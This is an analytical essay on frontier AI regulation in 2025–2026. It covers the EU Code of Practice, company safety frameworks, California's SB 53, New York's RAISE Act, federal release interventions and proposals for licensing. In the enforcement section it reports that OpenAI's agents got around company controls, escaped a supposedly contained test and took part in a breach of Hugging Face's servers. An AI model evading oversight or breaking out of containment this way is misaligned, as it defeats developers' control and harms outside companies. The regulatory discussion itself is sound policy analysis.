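Signatories of the Code promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. As a signatory, Anthropic is still committed to a version of the promise it dropped from its own policy. Each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Code sets conditions on them. For each of the four listed risks, a signatory must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model's capabilities or its safeguards fail, and must estimate when the model will reach the next level.

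These rules fill some of the gaps in the companies' frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer has one for persuasion. As signatories, both companies need levels for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation.

The Code also addresses several weaknesses in testing:

- Testers must put at least as much skill into bringing out a model's abilities as the relevant attackers could.
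- Outside evaluators need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. UK AISI, for example, ran out of time with GPT-6 Astra.
- A company must send the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test. In 2025, none of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues checked contained even one sample question.
- It must also describe foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold.

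CSET judges that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". But much of it relies on words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", so its strength will depend on how the AI Office interprets them. A company can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, finds nobody qualified and allows for the extra uncertainty. The AI Office normally receives the full report by the time of release, but the public gets at most a summary.

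### How OpenAI turned its policy into a compliance document

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers the four risks listed in the Code: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also covers model reporting, security, incident response, advice from outside experts and updates to the framework.

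About a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, harmful manipulation reappeared in a company document because the Code requires it. The law can therefore make a company keep reviewing a risk after the company has decided that the risk doesn't belong in its own policy.

The new governance document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond current law. Keeping these practices in a separate document may limit what California can enforce. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", which the law defines as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general could argue that this definition includes the Preparedness Framework. If a court disagreed, breaking OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical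 model would carry no penalty of its own unless the governance document repeated the promise.

Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, so the same question could arise there. This arrangement lets a company try out ambitious promises without risking a fine each time it fails to keep one. But readers of the more ambitious policy may not realise that only the compliance framework might be legally enforceable.

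### The federal government, state laws and releases

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Overriding a state law takes federal legislation or a successful court challenge, so an executive order cannot do it alone. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

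SB 53 does not apply where a conflict with federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least equivalent. Pozza, Scott and White see a tension between New York's separate 72-hour rule and the administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state laws with one federal law. A single law would be simpler for companies, but it would strengthen safety only if it required at least as much as the state laws it replaced.

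The administration opposes state rules but has been directly involved in decisions about model releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

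Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The argument is persuasive about the government's power over companies, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to seek approval before a release, even if the law doesn't require it. But the system lacks much of what normally comes with a licence, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a clear right of appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to every company, or what a company would have to show to keep its model on sale.

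### The UK, China and international talks

No international agreement yet sets a binding capability threshold. The UK wants an international agreement on human control of AI. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter.

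The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither statement defines a level of capability at which a developer must stop.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November by six countries and ten companies, promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year.

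### The first enforcement cases

Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its models on 20 July 2026, so its deadline was 25 July. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the AI Act.

California may not have required a report. An incident that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is reportable under SB 53 only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but whether they deceived the company is debatable. New York will use the same definition, so its shorter deadline won't help with such incidents unless its new office adds to the reporting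 rules.

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August it used its new powers for the first time, requiring leading developers to provide information about security, safety and copyright. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the AI Office had judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests. The requests cover, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. A lawyer told The Next Web that companies can be fined for refusing to answer, misleading the regulator or blocking an evaluation.

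Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Any case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models that a company hasn't put on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. OpenAI could argue that the model mainly responsible was a research model it never meant to release. It could also argue that real-world testing means a trial a developer chooses to run outside the laboratory, and that it never chose to test its models on Hugging Face. The Commission could reply that the exemption should not cover an attack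 on a real company's servers, whatever the developer intended. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the companies' reading prevails, the AI Act would not cover some of the most dangerous stages of a model's development. Signatories of the Code promise to manage risks during development as well, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act's reach. The state laws, by contrast, explicitly require frameworks to address the internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also normally send the state a summary of their assessments every three months.

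On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

The plaintiffs have to sue under a different law because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The companies can argue that California's legislature considered the same dangers and chose disclosure over a halt. The plaintiffs can answer that SB 53 expressly leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place. But even if the court accepts that answer, it would still have to decide which models are too dangerous to build, without a threshold from the legislature.

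### Disclosure, fixed limits or licensing

Lawmakers can require disclosure without first deciding at what point a model becomes dangerous. This is very useful because researchers still disagree about how much a given capability adds to the risk. Reports on tests and incidents also give lawmakers evidence for stricter rules later. But disclosure alone doesn't make a model safer. A company could publish an accurate account of a dangerous model, release it under a framework that allows this, and still comply fully with SB 53. California's legislature acknowledged in the Act that safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

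The public will also see only part of what companies disclose. Both states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from their public records laws. They will instead publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but it makes voters and customers less able to put pressure on a particular company.

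A fixed limit could stop development before a model becomes dangerous, and a company could not loosen it by rewriting its policy. If every developer faced the same limit, none would fall behind its competitors by stopping. Choosing the limit is difficult because nobody can yet derive a compute or perplexity threshold from a given harm, and if the limit is defined by an ability, evaluators can disagree about whether a model has reached it. Countries would also have to verify that others were complying, and the Shenzhen talks produced no published arrangement for doing so.

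Under a licensing system, a regulator would examine each model before release and could weigh its abilities against its safeguards. This would address the problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause, because careless developers would have to meet the same standard as careful ones. GovAI argues that if Anthropic considers collective action the central problem, it should push harder for strong regulation.

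Kapoor and Narayanan object to licensing on the grounds that open-weight models would soon spread the same abilities anyway. Licensing also depends on the regulator having access to the model, because without it the regulator has no sound basis for approving or refusing a licence. EU officials spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed only in June, according to The Next Web. The withdrawal of Fable 5 also raises the concern that a government could use its licensing power without explaining its standard. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but the regulator would still need enough skilled staff to test each model before the developer released its successor.
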